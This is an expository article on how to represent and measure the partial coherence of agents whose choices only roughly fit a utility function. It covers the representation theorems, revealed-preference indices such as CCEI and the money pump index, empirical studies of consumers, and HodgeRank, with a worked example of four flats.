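# Partial coherence of preferences: representing agents whose choices only roughly fit a utility function

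## Coherent preferences and the ways they fail

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that the agent prefers options with higher numbers. An agent is coherent when a single utility function accounts for all its preferences or choices. Under risk, a coherent agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

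Few real agents meet that standard. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or have no view about how A and B compare, or pick A today and B tomorrow from the same options. Still, some utility function usually fits a good part of most people's choices. Such agents are partly coherent, meaning that they fit a utility function in some respects, or to some measurable degree, but not fully. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have modelled them formally in quite different ways. The differences matter most to anyone who wants to compare or add up values, because the usual methods for doing so start from utility functions.

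The word "utility" can mislead because its meaning has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists before the twentieth century largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and they used "utility" to mean the amount of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure such amounts accurately and that social scientists should study only how people rank their options. Since then, economists have started from preferences instead of pleasure, and a utility function is a numerical summary of those preferences.

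### Preferences and choices

A preference is an attitude of regarding one option as better than another, whereas a choice is an act. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by what people choose instead of by this attitude, and part of this programme succeeded. Suppose a shopper who takes x when y is also on offer never takes y alone on another occasion when both are on offer. Daniel Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023) that we can then construct a full ranking from the shopper's choices, and that the shopper acts as if following it.

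Hausman denies that this ranking is the shopper's preference. In *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so by Samuelson's definition he preferred death to eloping. He plainly did not, since he falsely believed that eloping was impossible. Choices are evidence of preferences only when combined with assumptions about beliefs. Most philosophers and decision theorists also treat preference as a judgment that explains choice, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists recent defences of the choice-based definition for empirical economics.

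This dispute affects what counts as incoherence. An agent whose choices reverse may have changed its beliefs but kept its preferences. And defining preference as choice rules out one kind of incoherence, the lack of a preference, because people always end up doing something.

### The axioms and the two representation theorems

Two conditions, completeness and transitivity, apply to preferences over any kind of option. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least as good as C.

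Hausman has a simple picture of what these two conditions achieve. Jill lists all her options on lined paper, better ones in higher rows, with ties sharing a row. Because her preferences are complete, every option finds a row. Because they are transitive, no option needs two. She then numbers the rows, larger numbers higher up, and the result is a utility function. That is the ordinal representation theorem: for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. (Infinite sets need a further technical condition.)

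Jill's numbers represent only the order of the rows. Any other numbers that keep the order work equally well, so it makes no sense to average them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two coin tosses. One toss leads to options with utilities 2 and 4, an average of 3, and the other leads to options with utilities 0 and 5, an average of 2.5. Changing the best option's utility from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second toss's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

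Utilities can represent more than the order of an agent's preferences if the agent also has preferences over lotteries, an approach used by Frank Ramsey in 1926 and by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

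This procedure relies on two further axioms about lotteries. Continuity holds when, for any A, B and C in ascending order of preference, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery between A and C. Many people who say they would reject any gamble between death and ten dollars, whatever the odds, would still accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar note. Independence holds when mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. If the traveller prefers A to B, she also prefers a one-in-three chance of A to a one-in-three chance of B, provided that she gets the same thing in the remaining cases. The rationale is that the two gambles differ only where one yields A and the other B, so only that difference should count.

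The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem ties the four axioms together. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery *L* by

EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*O*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*O*₂) + …,

where *p*₁ is the probability of outcome *O*₁, and so on. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit: *au* + *b* serves as well as *u* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. The traveller's 0, 3/4 and 1 can become 1, 4 and 5, but Bangkok stays three quarters of the way up. Hausman compares this to temperature, which people can measure in centigrade or Fahrenheit.

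Even these richer numbers can't be compared between people. Two travellers may give identical answers about every lottery even though one would love Cardiff and hate Amsterdam, while the other finds all three cities bearable. Adding their utilities requires a further assumption about how their units compare.

Both theorems are also all-or-nothing. One cycle among a thousand comparisons rules out an exact utility function just as surely as deciding all thousand by coin toss would, and neither theorem provides a way to measure how much less coherent the coin-toss choices are.

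### Ways to fall short

A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start. If a different feature stands out in each comparison, a car buyer might prefer B to A because B is faster, C to B because C is safer, and A to C because A is better looking. No utility function fits these preferences, since *u*(A) would have to be larger than itself. Cycles also expose the buyer to a money pump, a series of trades that the buyer finds acceptable individually but that together leave the buyer worse off for certain.

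A gap is a pair of options between which the agent has no preference but is not indifferent either. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may have such a gap. If they were indifferent, a slightly better salary in law would make them prefer law, but with a gap it need not. Some gaps close in only one way once the agent reflects or learns more, while others could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for gaps that never close, and its example is the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

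Choices also vary at random. A diner choosing between the same soup and the same salad on twenty days will seldom pick the same one every time. Psychologists therefore often test transitivity on probabilities of choice. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) uses a version from earlier work called weak stochastic transitivity. It holds when an agent who picks *a* over *b* at least half the time, and *b* over *c* at least half the time, also picks *a* over *c* at least half the time.

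Psychologists have long disputed whether people's preferences are really cyclic or are consistent rankings obscured by noisy choices. In 1969 Amos Tversky published an experiment using a series of simple gambles in which each slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some students chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance when comparing the extremes. Tversky selected the eight of 18 students who showed this pattern in a pretest, had them choose 20 times from each of ten pairs, and found significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity in five of them. Iverson and Falmagne later corrected an error in his statistical test and found that only one student's violations were significant. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that unambiguous evidence was still lacking.

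Bayesian reanalyses that Ranyard and colleagues review have since found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight students, and for more than a fifth of the participants in four replications. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to provoke cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. So real cycles do exist, though the best evidence comes from options that experimenters picked to bring them out.

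Preferences can also depend on how options are described and what else is available. A shopper may buy mince labelled "75% lean" but refuse the same mince labelled "25% fat", and a diner may prefer fish to steak until the waiter mentions a third dish. Economists usually assume that preferences do not depend on context, an assumption Hausman calls "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization".

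Violations of independence appear only under risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed weekend by the sea to an 80 per cent chance of a fortnight's tour. If they must first win a raffle with a one-in-four chance to get either option, the chances fall to 25 per cent for the weekend and 20 per cent for the tour. Many people would find it natural to switch to the tour. Independence rules out this switch because the raffle mixes each option with the same 75 per cent chance of nothing. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known choices of this kind. A person who switches may still have a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries, but that ranking can't be represented by the expected value of a utility function.

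Finally, preferences change over time. Someone might set an alarm for six to go running, then prefer to sleep when it rings. Their preferences at each moment may be coherent on their own. Hausman thinks that changing preferences is not in itself irrational, and that economists assume stable preferences mainly to keep the theory usable.

These failures do not lie on one scale, so "partly coherent" can mean several things. An agent with gaps may violate only completeness, and filling in the missing preferences may make it fully coherent. Most decision theorists, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, require that such a completion be possible. Adding preferences cannot remove a cycle, because one of the existing preferences has to change. For the diner with the soup and salad, the question is whether a steady ranking lies behind the variation, and for the late sleeper, it is whose ranking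 counts. An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, and the two theorems give no way to weigh the standards against each other.

One failure of coherence can also lead to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, with the other two colors tied in each comparison. These preferences form a cycle because the ties are not transitive. The red ball in box 3, for instance, ties with both of the other red balls, although the buyer prefers the one in box 1 to the one in box 2.

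A small number of cycles is weak evidence that an agent has a transitive ranking and makes occasional mistakes, because random choices can also produce few cycles. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that various random procedures for choosing among three alternatives produce transitive choices with fairly high probability. Even fair coin tosses produce them three-quarters of the time, since only two of the eight possible outcomes of three pairwise choices are cycles.

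### How to describe the options

All these diagnoses assume that the same option can appear in more than one choice. Whether it does depends on how one describes the options. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a case from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest may take one of two pieces of fruit, and the host eats the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. These preferences form a cycle if the options are described only by the fruit the guest takes. The cycle disappears if the description also includes what is left for the host, because taking the big apple and leaving the small one is then a different option from taking the big apple and leaving the orange.

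In Sen's case the finer description is clearly better. Coarse descriptions can make coherent preferences look incoherent. Hausman, for example, has no general preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", because his preference depends on whether it is breakfast time or a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. But refinement has no natural stopping point. The philosopher John Broome imagined a man named Maurice who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home would look cowardly if the alternative were the mountains. If we split "home" into home-instead-of-Rome and home-instead-of-mountains, he ranks home-instead-of-Rome first, then Rome, mountaineering, and home-instead-of-mountains, and the cycle disappears. Broome worries that anyone can redescribe the options in this way to defend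 any preferences, in which case transitivity rules out nothing.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah states the problem in its most general form while asking whether highly intelligent AI systems must have goals. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Define *U*(*h*, *a*) as 1 if the agent would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent's actual behaviour scores 1 at every step, so no other behaviour can do better. Even a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function defined this way. The construction requires utility to depend on whole histories. If utility can depend only on snapshots of the world, maximizing it does restrict behaviour, but Shah points out that snapshots cannot capture everything of interest.

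Broome proposed two remedies. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other allows finer distinctions but requires indifference between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Both depend on a view about which preferences are reasonable, which a pure theory of consistency was supposed to avoid. James Dreier tried to assume less. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering, although Maurice could never face that choice. If he does, his cycle reflects something he cares about. Mamou objects with the example of a woman who makes exactly Maurice's choices because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She seems no less reasonable than Maurice, but she need not pass Dreier's test. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*,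 Filipović criticizes the general strategy of saving the axioms by redescribing outcomes.

For measuring coherence, it is enough to describe options in a way that balances fit against simplicity, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. If no option ever comes up twice under a description, an observer cannot catch the agent in an inconsistency, but cannot predict its next choice either. A useful description lets options recur, and the observer fixes it before looking at the choices. Any claim that an agent is coherent, or 90 per cent coherent, is relative to such a description.

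### Four flats

We can compare the different methods with a small example. There are four flats, A, B, C and D, and an agent chooses between each pair ten times. The description of an option includes only the flat itself, not the day, the order of viewing or the other flat in the pair.

| Pair | Choices |
|---|---|
| A and B | A 8 times, B 2 times |
| B and C | B 7 times, C 3 times |
| C and A | C 6 times, A 4 times |
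| A and D | A 9 times, D once |
| B and D | B 9 times, D once |
| C and D | C 8 times, D 2 times |

The agent usually takes flat A over B, B over C, and C over A. These majority choices form a cycle, so no utility function can match all of them. A utility function can still capture part of what the agent values. It should rank D last, because D loses to every other flat and wins only 4 of its 30 comparisons.

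Suppose the agent has to share the flat with a friend, or sign a lease that binds it for ten years. If everyone concerned had a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, one could settle how to compare the units and then add utilities across the two people or the ten years. The agent with the four flats has no such function, so it is unclear what to combine instead. The wiki entry *Values* calls the utility function an idealization and lists the alternatives to it among the open problems of agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are.

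## How far a set of choices is from any utility function

The representation theorems separate agents that fit a utility function exactly from all the others. To measure how far the others are from fitting one, economists have mostly studied a shopper's purchases as prices change. The prices show what else the shopper could have bought and how much money that would have saved.

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

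Suppose an agent buys two goods on two occasions. The first time, the goods cost 1 and 2 per unit, and the agent buys 2 units of the first and 5 of the second, written (2,5). The second time, they cost 2 and 1, and the agent buys (6,0). It spends 12 each time.

At the first prices, (6,0) would have cost 6. The agent could have bought it and had 6 left for more of either good, so if it likes having more, it prefers (2,5) to (6,0). At the second prices, (2,5) would have cost 9. By the same reasoning, the agent prefers (6,0) to (2,5), so no utility function fits both purchases.

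Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. A bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the agent bought it when the other cost no more. Choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, if they contain a cycle of any length in which each bundle is directly revealed preferred to the next and at least one was bought when the next was strictly cheaper.

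Afriat's theorem, from 1967, shows that GARP is exactly the right test. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state it as an equivalence between three conditions on a finite set of purchases, where the agent buys bundle *x*ᵢ at prices *p*ᵢ:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best the agent could afford. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.)
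- There are numbers *U*ᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that *U*ᵢ ≤ *U*ⱼ + λⱼ *p*ⱼ·(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) for every pair of purchases.

In the third condition, *U*ᵢ is the utility of bundle *i*, and λⱼ is what an extra unit of money was worth to the agent at purchase *j*. In the example, the inequalities become *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 3λ₂ and *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − 6λ₁, so each bundle would need a lower utility than the other. For longer records, the inequalities can be checked quickly by linear programming.

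The theorem also shows that GARP is a weak condition. If some utility function that rewards having more fits the purchases, then a continuous and concave one fits them too. A finite record of purchases at fixed prices therefore cannot show that an agent's preferences lack those properties.

### Measuring a violation

Afriat also proposed the most popular measure, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It shrinks every budget by the same proportion, so that a rejected bundle counts as worse only if it cost no more than a share *e* of what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which all violations disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, the preference for (2,5) over (6,0) remains until 12*e* falls below 6, but the reverse preference disappears once 12*e* falls below 9. Removing either preference breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 9/12, or 0.75. Economists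 usually take this to mean the agent wastes up to a quarter of its budget, though some read it as a limit on how well the agent can tell bundles apart.

In 1990 Hal Varian suggested cutting each budget by a separate amount, keeping the cuts as small as possible overall. Here this means leaving the first budget unchanged and cutting the second by 25 per cent, an average cut of 12.5 per cent. Houtman and Maks had proposed in 1985 finding the largest consistent subset of the choices. In this example that subset contains one purchase out of two, and it would still contain one if the agent had overspent by a penny each time.

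Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced a fourth measure in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). They imagine an arbitrageur who buys each bundle at the prices the agent faced when buying the other, paying 6 for (6,0) and 9 for (2,5), and then sells both to the agent for 12 each. The profit is 24 − 15 = 9. The money pump index is this profit divided by the agent's total spending, 9/24, or 0.375. When an agent has several violations, Echenique and colleagues take the mean or median of the index over them.

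The two numbers differ because the CCEI depends only on the link that breaks with the smallest budget cut, while the money pump index adds up the losses over the whole cycle. The gap can be large. In an example adapted from Echenique and colleagues, an agent makes three purchases that form a cycle and cost 1, 1 and 10. The first two rejected bundles cost exactly as much as the ones the agent bought, and the third cost only 0.1. The slightest cut to the budgets breaks the two ties, so the CCEI is 1, the same as for perfectly consistent choices. But the arbitrageur makes 9.9 on sales of 12, so the money pump index is 0.825.

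### Choices without prices

The four flats from the previous section have no prices, which rules out most of these measures. Apesteguia and Ballester's *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015) proposes the swaps index, which needs only the choices. For any strict ranking of the options, we can count how many of the options on offer in each choice rank above the chosen one, and then average these counts over all the choices. The swaps index is the lowest average that any strict ranking achieves.

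When every choice is between two options, this means counting the choices that a ranking contradicts. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts two choices between A and B, three between B and C, six between C and A, and four involving D. That makes 15 out of 60, an index of 0.25. The next best ranking, C, A, B, D, contradicts 17.

The cycle accounts for only two of these contradictions. The other 13 arise because the agent chose both ways within every pair, so any ranking must contradict at least the less common choices in each.

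With larger menus, the swaps index also measures how bad a choice was. Under the ranking A, B, C, D, choosing D from all four flats requires three swaps, while choosing B requires only one. Houtman and Maks's measure counts either choice as one mistake.

Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that minimizing swaps can recover an agent's true ranking from choices that contain errors. The true ranking is among those with the fewest swaps if, for every pair of options, the agent picks the better one at least as often as the worse one from menus that contain both, and strictly more often when those two are the only options. Several common models of random error meet this condition, but an agent that often overlooks a good option may not.

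No ranking of the flats meets the condition, because the majority choices form a cycle. The agent chose C six times and A four times, which could be chance. If so, it may well rank the flats A, B, C, D and make errors. But if the six-to-four split would persist over thousands of choices, the theorem gives no reason to think that the best-fitting ranking is what the agent really prefers.

### How consistent people are

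Echenique and colleagues tested 494 households using two years of food purchases, recorded at the checkouts of four grocery stores in a Midwestern US city. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods. Of the 494, 396 violated GARP, but most violations were small. The average money pump index was about 6 per cent, or $12.80 of the $213 spent on food in a typical month, and the average CCEI was 0.976.

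Some violations may not be real, because the recorded shelf prices leave out coupons. Echenique and colleagues calculated how large an apparent money pump price errors of that size could create for a perfectly consistent shopper, and every violation fell within that range. But their test tends to find shoppers consistent. They had to assume price errors a fifth as large before the test rejected consistency for even 5 per cent of the violations.

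Experiments avoid the problem of unknown prices. In a common design, participants divide tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one will pay out and that each is equally likely. The exchange rate from tokens to cash differs between the accounts and changes every round, so each round has its own budget. In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and co-authors published an experiment of this kind, with 25 budgets and a nationally representative sample of Dutch people. The participants' average CCEI was 0.881. Researchers have since used these scores to measure the quality of people's decisions and to help explain differences in wealth.

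If the CCEI measures a general ability, people who are consistent in experiments should also be consistent in shops. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers made 22 token decisions, and the chain supplied records of their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. The average CCEIs were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but individual scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

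Within each setting, four indices agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.81, but none of them correlated across settings, so the choice of index does not explain the lack of correlation. A second experiment had 302 other customers divide money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Correlations between these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. So a consistency score seems to describe a person in a particular setting, and it is risky to treat a score from one experiment as a measure of how rational someone is.

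### Long records and rare mistakes

Crawford and Pless (2026) report far worse scores in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* They used purchases that 1,664 Danish households scanned by barcode in 2015, and treated each shopping day as a separate choice. From the average CCEI of 0.51, they conclude that households waste nearly half of their day-to-day budgets.

That conclusion is too strong, because a household's CCEI depends only on the worst cycle in its record. A score of 0.51 means that the household's purchases that year included a cycle in which every rejected bundle cost at most about half as much as the one it bought. The rest of its shopping could have been perfectly consistent. Extra purchases can lower a CCEI but never raise it, and these households had about 129 shopping days each, compared with 26 periods in the American data. Crawford and Pless think this accounts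 for most of the difference, and they see the daily data as an advantage because people choose day by day.

Another problem is that a household's record shows a price only for what it bought that day, so 98 per cent of the prices were missing. Crawford and Pless filled them in with random draws from the prices recorded for the same product, which may have created savings that no household could have made. Households that reported more stress and more worry about money had higher scores, which suggests the scores were not only noise. But those reports and the households' demographics together explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

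*Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data* (Dembo, 2019) shows that the problem with long records is general. If an agent has a stable utility function but occasionally slips and buys a random bundle it can afford, the chance that it passes GARP falls to zero as the number of choices grows. Its CCEI approaches the same value as that of an agent that always chooses at random, because in the limit the CCEI depends on how bad a mistake can be, not on how often the agent makes one.

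The other measures have different faults. Varian's average is not determined by the single worst cycle, but it depends on what the agent likes. Someone who wants equal amounts of two goods and someone who always buys the cheaper one can make mistakes equally often and get different scores. Houtman and Maks's subset measure underestimates the number of mistakes, since some mistakes don't conflict with the agent's other choices.

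Dembo instead estimates the error rate directly, assuming that each choice is either the agent's true one or, with a fixed probability, a random error. In an earlier token experiment with 47 participants and 50 rounds, the middle half of the participants had estimated error rates between 5 and 14.5 per cent. An error rate is easier to interpret than a CCEI, and adding rounds doesn't push it down. However, the method relies on an assumption about what errors look like, and in simulations its estimates were usually somewhat too low.

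### Comparing people with random choosers

A high score is weak evidence of coherent preferences if random choices would score as well. To check for this, Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 drawing random purchases from the same budgets and counting how often they violate GARP.

The two-budget example would be a poor test, because random purchases would usually pass it. The two budget lines cross at (4,4), and a violation of GARP requires each purchase to fall on the third of its line that was also affordable at the other prices. Random purchases both do so one time in nine, so a random agent passes eight times out of nine. The sixty choices between flats are a more demanding test. If the agent had tossed a coin for each, even the best ranking would have contradicted more than 22 of them on average, compared with 15 for the actual choices.

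Chen and colleagues found that their customers' choices were much more consistent than random choices. Only 1.5 per cent of the simulated random participants in the token experiment and 6.2 per cent of the simulated supermarket shoppers had a CCEI above 0.9.

They then made a stricter comparison, keeping each person's own ways of dividing the money but shuffling them between budgets to remove any response to prices. For 77 per cent of people in the experiment, fewer than one in twenty of their shuffled records had a higher CCEI than the real one. In the supermarket, this was true of only 23 per cent of the same people, although the average CCEI was practically identical. The comparison can understate the coherence of shoppers who split their money in nearly the same way every month, because steady shares fit a utility function but shuffling them changes little. Even so, a CCEI of 0.94 can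 be strong evidence in one setting, and weak evidence in another, that someone responds coherently to prices.

The comparison with random choice can fail when there are many goods. When Echenique and colleagues simulated random purchases on their households' budgets, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones. They concluded that random purchases were a poor benchmark, because random behaviour can look very close to rational.

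Crawford and Tian prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying but stay within fixed bounds. A random basket of many goods nearly always puts only a small share of the money into each good, so its cost depends on the general level of prices. Comparing two such baskets mostly shows when money could buy more, and comparisons of that kind do not form cycles. A violation requires baskets that concentrate spending on particular goods, and those are a tiny fraction of the possible baskets.

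Random choices often pass GARP even when the number of goods is not large. In simulations with price variation taken from Denver shopping data, more than 90 per cent of random choosers passed with ten purchases and nine goods. With fifty purchases, 95 per cent passed once there were 20 goods.

Careful choice of budgets can make the test harder to pass by choosing at random. Crawford and Tian extended the budget design of the Dutch experiment to 20 goods and 25 budgets, and 60 per cent of random choosers passed, compared with 99 per cent at the Denver prices. The test can also be made stricter by sorting the goods into groups and requiring consistency within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods in six groups of four, the pass rate for ten purchases fell from nearly 100 per cent to at most 7 per cent. This assumes that what the agent wants within one group does not depend on what it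 has from the others. If bread and butter are in different groups, someone who buys more butter when there is bread in the house could fail the test despite having perfectly coherent preferences.

### Different failures behind one score

Choices can pass GARP without being sensible. Suppose a participant in the token experiment always puts everything into the first account, even when the second is just as likely to pay out and offers a better exchange rate. Those choices fit a utility function that puts almost all its weight on the first account, so their CCEI is 1.

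Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, deal with this by calculating several CCEIs for each person, each time allowing fewer utility functions. They reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money between three assets in 50 rounds. The participants knew that one asset had a one-in-three chance of paying out, but not how the remaining probability was split between the other two. Only 20 people (13 per cent) made choices that fully fit a utility function.

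The next score allows only utility functions that treat the two uncertain assets alike and never favour a gamble that is plainly worse given the known probabilities. On this score, 68 per cent of people were above 0.9, but only 29 per cent were when Dembo and colleagues required expected utility with equal probabilities for all three assets. The size of each drop from one score to the next shows where a person departs from the theory. A single score for expected utility could be equally low for someone whose choices contradict each other and someone who is only wary of unknown probabilities, but the first person scores low from the start and the second scores well until the last steps.

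### When extractable money is a sound measure

An arbitrageur can profit from an agent whose choices fit a utility function perfectly. This weakens the intuitive case for the money pump index, which is that losing money for nothing looks like a real cost of incoherence. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes a consumer who buys (1,1) when both goods cost 1, and (2,2) when both cost 2. An arbitrageur who trades against these purchases loses 2 in the first period and gains 4 in the second. The consumer still satisfies GARP, because they could not afford the larger bundle in the first period. They may just want more during a holiday season, when prices are high.

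Ruling out every such pump is therefore a stronger condition than GARP. Lanier and colleagues show that a person's purchases meet this condition exactly when they maximize the sum of one unchanging utility function over all periods, with money moving freely between periods. A person may fail this condition simply because their needs vary over time or they cannot borrow.

The remedy is to forbid the arbitrageur from losing money in any round. Under that rule, an agent can lose money exactly when it violates GARP. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most an arbitrageur can extract equals the agent's minimum waste. For a given utility function, the waste is the agent's actual spending minus the least it could have spent to reach the same total utility without spending more in any period than it actually did. The minimum waste is the smallest such difference over all utility functions. In the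 two-budget example, the maximum extraction and the minimum waste are both 9, because the agent could have swapped the order of its purchases and paid 15 instead of 24.

The result depends on the arbitrageur following the best strategy over the whole record. An average over violations, as in the original index, can rise even when the agent becomes more consistent. Lanier and colleagues give an example with three purchases and four violations, worth 2, 1, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.5. A tiny change to the third purchase removes the two smaller violations and raises the average to 2. The most that an arbitrageur can extract stays at 2.

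This maximum is also easy to compute by linear programming, whereas the averaged index quickly becomes impractical to compute as records grow. The maximum is still an amount of money, so comparing people requires dividing it by what they spend. It also requires prices, which choices between flats do not have.

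## Separating the consistent part of a preference from its cycles

The best ranking of the four flats contradicts a quarter of the agent's choices, but that figure does not show where in the ranking the inconsistencies are. If each preference comes with a strength, a method called HodgeRank can locate them by splitting the preferences into a part that fits a utility function exactly and a part that consists only of cycles. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed the method in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* to rank items such as films and web pages from large, incomplete datasets, but it works equally well on one agent's choices.

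### Preferences as flows

For the flats, a natural measure of strength is the margin, the share of choices for one option minus the share for the other. The agent chose A over B eight times out of ten, so A's margin over B is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and B's margin over A is −0.6.

The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with each flat as a point and a line joining every pair that the agent has compared. Each margin is a flow along its line. Scores assigned to the flats fit perfectly if every margin equals the difference between its two flats' scores. The margins around any loop would then add up to zero, because the differences cancel. Around A, B and C they add up to 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2, so no scores fit perfectly.

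HodgeRank picks the scores that fit best by least squares. If *Y*ᵢⱼ is the margin of option *i* over option *j*, and *s*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, it minimizes the sum of

(*Y*ᵢⱼ − (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))²

over all the pairs compared. Only differences between scores matter, so we can make the scores add up to zero.

At the best fit, each option's leftover margins sum to zero. If A's leftovers had a positive total, raising A's score slightly would improve the fit. When the agent has compared all *n* options with each other, this condition makes each option's score the sum of its margins divided by *n*. Voting theorists know this as the Borda count.

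### The four flats

Flat A has margins of 0.6 over B, −0.2 over C and 0.8 over D. They add up to 1.2, so A's score is 0.30. B scores 0.15, C scores 0.10 and D scores −0.55.

| Pair | Margin | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| C over A | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| A over D | 0.8 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| B over D | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
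| C over D | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

The squared margins add up to 2.2, the squared differences in scores to 1.7, and the squared leftovers to 0.5. So 77 per cent of the total is consistent and 23 per cent is cyclic.

Nearly all of the cyclic part (0.485 out of 0.5) lies on the three pairs among A, B and C. The three comparisons with D have squared margins totalling 1.64, of which the scores leave only 0.015 unexplained. Because the agent's inconsistency is almost entirely among A, B and C, someone choosing on its behalf can safely rule out D, but the scores are a poor guide to choosing among the other three.

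The sizes add up because the two parts are orthogonal, the equivalent for flows of being at right angles. A squared margin is the squared difference in scores, plus the squared leftover, plus twice the product of the difference and the leftover. When these products are added over all pairs, each option's score is multiplied by the total of that option's leftovers, which is zero. The products therefore sum to zero, which shows that the parts are orthogonal, and only the squares remain, as in Pythagoras's theorem.

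### Triangles and longer loops

The cyclic part splits again into flows around triangles and flows around longer loops. A triangle is a set of three options, each of which the agent has compared with the other two.

*Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) gives an example with no triangles. Four options form a square, and nobody has compared the options at opposite corners. Each side has a flow of 2, all in the same direction around the square. To fit this flow exactly, the scores would have to rise by 2 on each of the four sides and still return to their starting value, which is impossible. The best-fitting scores are all zero, and the whole flow belongs to the long-loop part.

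The long-loop part is orthogonal to the triangle part as well. Multiplying one unit of flow around a triangle by any other flow, pair by pair, and adding up the products gives the other flow's total around that triangle. The long-loop part has a total of zero around every triangle, so it is orthogonal to every flow built from triangles. The squared sizes of the three parts therefore add up to the squared size of the original preferences.

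Jiang and colleagues call the triangle part local inconsistency and the long-loop part global inconsistency. They imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or on how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. They suggest that when the long-loop part is small, we can trust the ranking of options that are far apart, but not of those that are close together.

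A long-loop part of zero doesn't show that the cycles are confined to closely ranked options. If the agent has compared every pair, triangles fill every loop and the long-loop part is zero, even if the cycles run from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Comparing one pair of opposite corners in Lim's square would divide it into two triangles and make all of its inconsistency local, without changing the four original preferences. As *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (2025) points out, the room for long-loop inconsistency depends on which pairs someone has compared, not on what they preferred. The leftovers on individual pairs are a better guide to where the cycles are.

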